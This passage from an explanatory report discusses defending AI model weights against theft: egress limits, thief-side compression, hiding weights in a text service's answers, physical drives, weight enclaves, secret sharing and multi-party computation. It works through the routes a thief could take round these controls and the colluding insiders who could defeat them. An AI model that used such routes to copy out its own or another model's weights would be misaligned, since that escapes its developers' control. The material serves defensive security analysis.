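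No custodian can hold what researchers remember, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Stolen ideas are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief needs computing power, data and engineers to apply them. But they can stay useful for longer, since one good training method can improve every later model.

Stolen ideas also weaken controls on chips. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that stole a year's worth of such progress could get the same performance with roughly a third of the computation.

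### Making a file heavy

Weights are as easy to copy as any other file, but they are very large. Ryan Greenblatt proposed using their size as a defence in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum. The defence is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. If the cap is low enough, even an attacker who controls every server inside can't send the weights out in a useful time, while customers still get their answers.

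Transferring the 1-terabyte model in the three-party example out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for the full terabyte | Time if the thief can shrink it 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |
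| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days |

The cap slows a theft, but someone still has to notice and stop it. If the security team has a 5% chance of noticing the theft each day, it will catch a 93-day theft about 99% of the time and a six-day theft about 26% of the time. A theft that takes years may not be worth finishing, because newer models will have overtaken the stolen one commercially.

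Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary egress controls around its weights.

How low a developer can set the cap depends on how many people use the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A cap of 1 megabit per second would then serve 360,000 people, more than enough for a model that a developer uses internally or shares with a few partners. A product with 100 million users would send out 3 terabytes of text a day, three times the size of the model in the example. Pictures and video would add far more. Spreading those users over 100 sites would cut each site's output to 30 gigabytes a day, but every site would need its own copy of the weights.

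Developers can compress the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to predict the text, so that only the less predictable parts took up much space. With versions of the model adapted to different topics, they compressed chat text from about 17 bits per token to less than 2. With that much compression, the 360,000 users would need only about 50 kilobits per second, and copying out the uncompressed terabyte at that speed would take about five years. The 100 million users would still receive about 140 gigabytes a day, and at that rate copying out the terabyte would take a week.

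They also tested limiting the large model's reply to ten bits. A small model outside the cap drafts an answer and asks a large model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it. On harder tests, this corrected between 7% and 38% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one could solve. Much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work. On one very hard exam, it corrected 7.9% of such problems with the large model's help and 6.5% when it answered its own questions. The large model also had access to the correct answer when it replied, which it wouldn't have in real use. Ten-bit answers are an interesting idea for the most dangerous models, but these results don't yet show that customers would find them useful.

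Thieves can also compress a model, and Brown and colleagues looked for the smallest version that a thief could repair with further training. They shrank a model of 1.5 billion parameters by what they describe as 16 times, and its score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When they shrank a model of 7 billion parameters to about a tenth of its original size, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, where guessing would give 25%. They put much less into repairing the larger model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They also suggest that a thief might shrink a 70-billion-parameter model 160-fold, but they based this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and didn't test whether that model still worked.

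Even if 16-fold compression is the practical limit, the developer would have to lower its cap from 1 megabit per second to about 60 kilobits per second to keep the theft at 93 days. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who hides weights in a text service's ordinary answers. On their assumptions, stealing a 1.8-trillion-parameter model would take about 16 years without compression and about six months with 32-fold compression. With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, that compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.2% to 83%.

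A developer can also check whether the answers leaving a server are ones that the model would have given. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tested such a check on public models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Two machines running the same model can give slightly different answers for innocent reasons, so the check has to tolerate some variation. The check protects against collusion only if the cloud operator that runs the server doesn't also run the checker.

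A cap on the outbound data rate does not protect small secrets. At 1 megabit per second, an insider can copy out a 32-byte key in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a test of 500 questions with 1,000 characters each in four seconds.

### Drives and weight enclaves

Someone can also carry data out of the building. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, a forum post, notes that weights have to leave a data centre either through its internet connection or physically, for example on a hard drive. A drive that records 1 gigabyte per second can store the whole terabyte in about 17 minutes. With another five minutes to walk out, the average speed is about 6 gigabits per second, thousands of times faster than a 1-megabit-per-second cap allows. Brown and colleagues exclude this route by assuming that the thief has no physical access, which is the wrong assumption to rely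 on when the thief may be an insider.

An egress limit therefore needs a secure environment around it. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard describes one, called a weight enclave. It contains only the systems that have to read the weights, such as those that train or run the model, and sits inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world.

Each enclave has to be in a single building, and no network cable may directly join two enclaves. A hardware device caps the data going out, so an attacker who takes over the software still can't raise the limit. Data too big for the cap has to travel on an encrypted drive. The developer also has to test regularly whether data can escape.

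The draft therefore makes the carried drive the official route for large transfers. This is sensible if nobody can connect a drive alone and the people who carry it don't have the key. A lone technician then can't use the route for theft, but the two people who supervise it might do so together. They could also run a second cable around the device that enforces the cap. The enclave makes theft conspicuous and forces a thief to find a partner, but two willing people with the right access could still defeat it.

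To keep the cap low, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written-out reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only summaries of results. A powerful model could also write a plan for an experiment that weaker models outside then carry out. All of this assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. Where that isn't true, the draft calls for other controls. It doesn't specify how low the cap should be, which is reasonable for a first version, but a developer could set a generous cap and still claim to have one.

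The greatest burden may fall on training, because developers who spread a training run over several sites have to move large amounts of data between them. Thiergart and colleagues say their rule might make such training infeasible, and speculate that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical drives. A developer may have to choose between fitting its largest runs into one building and accepting a weaker barrier between several buildings.

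### Splitting the weights

An enclave keeps the whole model in one place. The parties could instead divide the model so that nobody holds a full copy.

Requiring several people to cooperate is easy while the model is in storage. With Shamir's scheme, five custodians could each hold a share of the weights, and any three shares would restore them. Each share would be as large as the original, so a 1-terabyte model would need 5 terabytes of storage. Encrypting the weights once and splitting the 32-byte key takes less space. Both versions tolerate two dishonest custodians. But the weights have to be restored to run the model on ordinary machines, and then one person who can read the machine's memory may be able to copy them.

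Multi-party computation avoids this by letting several parties calculate with shares that they never combine. Take a model with a single weight, 7, and again keep only remainders after division by 17. One party holds 15 and the other holds 9, which add up to 24 and so leave 7. To multiply the weight by an input of 3:

1. The party with 15 calculates 45, which leaves 11.
2. The party with 9 calculates 27, which leaves 10.
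3. They add 11 and 10 to get 21, which leaves 4.

That is the right answer, since 7 × 3 = 21 also leaves 4, and neither party has told the other its share. In this example, anyone who knows the input can work out the weight from the result, but a real model combines billions of weights in each answer. Multiplying by a known input is easy, but a language model also has steps in which the parties must multiply or compare two hidden numbers, and each of these steps requires them to exchange messages.

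Those messages make the method very slow. In 2023, researchers reported that PUMA, which divides the work among three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. A 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. An unprotected model of that size can produce perhaps 30 tokens per second on a single graphics chip, so PUMA is around 9,000 times slower, though partly because the hardware differs. If the 1-terabyte model has 500 billion parameters and the time grows in proportion, each token would take about six hours.

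Later systems are faster, but still too slow to serve a frontier model. The method could suit a rare calculation on a small model, where the parties can wait. PUMA also assumes that every server follows the protocol, and any two of its three operators could pool their shares and recover the weights.

Another approach takes less computation. It gives each party some of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. The parties pass intermediate results along the chain, so each works at nearly full speed. But each party holds real weights, so a thief could collect the pieces one at a time. In 2025, researchers at the company Pluralis proposed a remedy called Unextractable Protocol Models, in which neighbouring parties keep changing their pieces in ways that cancel out across the whole model. The model behaves as before, but pieces copied at different times don't fit together.

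In reported tests, changing the model's pieces every 30 seconds slowed it by about 3%. A thief who combined mismatched pieces and retrained the result needed at least 60% as much data as training a model from scratch would take. The tests used models with about a billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

Brown and colleagues tested a related defence, in which a server keeps changing the form of its own weights, and found that an attacker could undo much of the change. They made a single recovered layer useful with very little retraining, but had much more trouble rebuilding a whole model. The defence therefore seems to make theft harder but not impossible.

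Changing the pieces also protects better against an outsider than against a coalition, because if all the parties agree to copy their pieces at the same time, the copies will fit together.

| Design | Who could assemble a full copy | Colluders it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file in storage, with its key split 3-of-5 | Three custodians, with access to the file | Two |
| The same file while an ordinary machine runs it | Anyone who can read the machine's memory | None |
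| Multi-party computation like PUMA's | Any two of the three operators | One |
| Layers divided among ten parties, with changing pieces | All ten, if they copy at the same moment | Nine, or fewer if they can retrain the missing layers |

These figures count independent parties. If one cloud company runs all ten machines, the ten parties are really one.

### Refusing before and after a copy

Mutual consent can block future use of controlled chips, but it can't recall model weights that have already been copied. Suppose the developer, the institute and the cloud operator are training a model on 10,000 controlled chips whose licence they must all renew every week. On day 30, the institute sees a worrying test result and refuses to renew, so the chips stop within a week. But if an insider took out an unencrypted checkpoint on day 29, the veto doesn't affect that copy, which can run on far fewer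 chips without licence control.

Encryption is the closest owners can get to taking back a file that has been copied. If every copy is encrypted and only controlled chips can decrypt it, the owners can disable all the copies at once, wherever they are, by refusing to renew the licence. This works only while the chips remain secure, and a single unencrypted copy permanently defeats it. The parties should therefore treat consent to an unprotected export as permanent, even if the contract gives them a right to withdraw it.

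Nobody can reverse a leak, so the risk grows with each site and each year. If each site that stores the weights has a 1% chance per year of leaking them, five sites have a 14% chance of at least one leak over three years. Closing four of them afterwards reduces the later risk but doesn't undo an earlier leak. It is better to start with one site and add others only when the need is clear.

After a leak, the owners may still be able to trace its source. Brown and colleagues hid a mark, which could record the time and the data centre, in one layer of a model's weights. The mark survived a modest amount of further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate removal. If each partner's copy carried a different mark, the owners could trace a stolen model that appeared in public to one partner, which might discourage leaks. However, two colluding partners could compare their copies to look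 for the marks, and if a spy service never publishes its copy, the owners have nothing to examine.

The table below shows how the three safeguards apply to the three shared assets. Most of the entries that list prevention depend on someone acting before the first copy is made.

| | Compute | Weights | Evaluation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual control | Prevents a lone insider from starting a large undeclared job, if the scheduler checks both approvals and neither approver controls it | Prevents a lone insider from exporting the weights, if the rule covers every route, including backups and drives | Prevents one employee from falsifying a score, if a second one checks the raw results; can't stop either from remembering questions |
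| Mutual consent | Prevents further use after a refusal, if the chips need regular renewal and the other parties lack enough uncontrolled ones | Prevents the first release, if the weights stay encrypted outside hardware that every party trusts; does nothing about an unprotected copy | Prevents a test with the wrong model or settings, if both sides verify them before handing over their keys |
| Independent custody | Only reveals missing chips if the custodian just inspects them; prevents unapproved jobs if it controls the building and the scheduler | Delays a theft, if the custodian enforces an egress limit and also controls who carries drives in and out | Only reveals changed questions or hidden test runs, if the custodian received the hashes and logs before anyone knew the score |
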